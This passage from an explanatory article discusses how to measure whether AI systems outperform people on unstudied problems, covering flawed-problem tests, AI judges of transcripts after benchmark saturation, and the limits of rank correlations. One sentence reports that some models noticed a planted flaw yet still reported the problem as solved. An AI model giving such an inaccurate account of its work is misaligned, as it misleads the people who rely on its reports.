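A more recent experiment, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), put the contradiction in the problem itself. It used 30 pairs of engineering problems, each with a consistent version and a version with a planted flaw. A solver should reject the flawed version, and testers can mark that response without knowing how to solve any unstudied part of the problem. In 275 of 279 rejections by 13 of the models, the model named the planted flaw, so these were rarely lucky guesses. Some models noticed a flaw and still reported the problem as solved.

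This design could compare people with AI on unstudied problems if both received the same pairs. It would show which is better at recognising impossible problems, a skill that is useful in research but is only part of problem-solving.

### Judging how a system reached its answer

Existing benchmarks may contain more information than their scores show. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compared 29 pairs of neighbouring systems on the leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and found no statistically reliable difference within any pair. But when two systems solve the same task, one may go straight to the answer while the other makes several mistakes and corrects them.

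*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether an AI judge can use such differences to estimate ability. The researchers kept only correct solutions to questions that the three best earlier models had all solved. The judge compared newer models' transcripts with those of earlier models whose ability was known. The researchers used these comparisons to estimate how well the newer models would do on harder questions, then checked the estimates against the models' actual results.

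The average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that assumed every new model had the average ability of the earlier ones. That baseline was weak, because new models are usually better than old ones. A fairer baseline would have added the typical improvement from one generation to the next. The judge's advantage was statistically clear only in coding and cybersecurity, not in science or mathematics.

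The method failed badly in early 2025 on the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models were much better at mathematics than the judge's comparisons suggested. The average squared error was 6.20 for them and 0.24 for other models from the same period. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts reduced the error for the reasoning models only to 3.37.

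An AI with a large lead on unstudied problems might also use methods that no earlier model had used, so this failure could recur where the estimate mattered most. The method also estimates ability on hard questions from behaviour on easy ones. Using it to test the attention claim would require assuming that ability on familiar problems carries over to unstudied ones, which is part of what is being tested. For now, the method can help rank AI systems after their scores have converged, but it cannot show how far they are ahead of people.

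### What agreement with existing benchmarks proves

SepaRank's correlation of 0.94 with average benchmark scores is evidence that it measures more than luck or bluffing. But the benchmarks consist largely of problems that people already know how to solve, so the correlation is not evidence that SepaRank works on unstudied problems. Many of the models' own questions were also about familiar facts, such as whether France has a land border with Brazil.

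A ranking of AI systems also leaves out the human score, which is needed to calculate an AI system's lead over humans. In this invented example, the three AI systems have the same order in every row, so the rank correlation between any two rows is perfect.

| Problems | Best human | AI 1 | AI 2 | AI 3 | Best AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studied | 75% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 15 points |
| Unstudied, if the attention claim is true | 30% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 50 points |
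| Unstudied, if the AI systems depend on human work | 60% | 20% | 30% | 40% | −20 points |

A high correlation can also hide large differences between AI systems. In the experiment with impossible engineering problems, 14 models were ranked by how many problems they solved and by how many flawed problems they rejected, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.70. Yet five models that solved between 13 and 19 of 25 problems rejected from 3 to 28 of the 30 flawed ones. Correlations are often high when a test includes both very weak and very strong models, even if the test cannot separate models of similar ability.

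A low correlation would also be hard to interpret. It could mean that the new test measures an ability that existing benchmarks miss, or only that its results are noisy. Testers could check by repeating the test with new questions. If it measures a real ability, the systems should rank in a similar order again.

Rankings would be more useful for testing the attention claim if they included people. Suppose the best human expert comes third on studied problems and ninth on unstudied ones of similar complexity. Six AI systems that ranked below the expert on studied problems then rank above the expert on unstudied ones, which is evidence that the claim holds for those systems. But if an AI is ahead of the expert in both rankings, the rankings cannot show whether its lead is larger on unstudied problems, so testers would still need scores that measure the gap.
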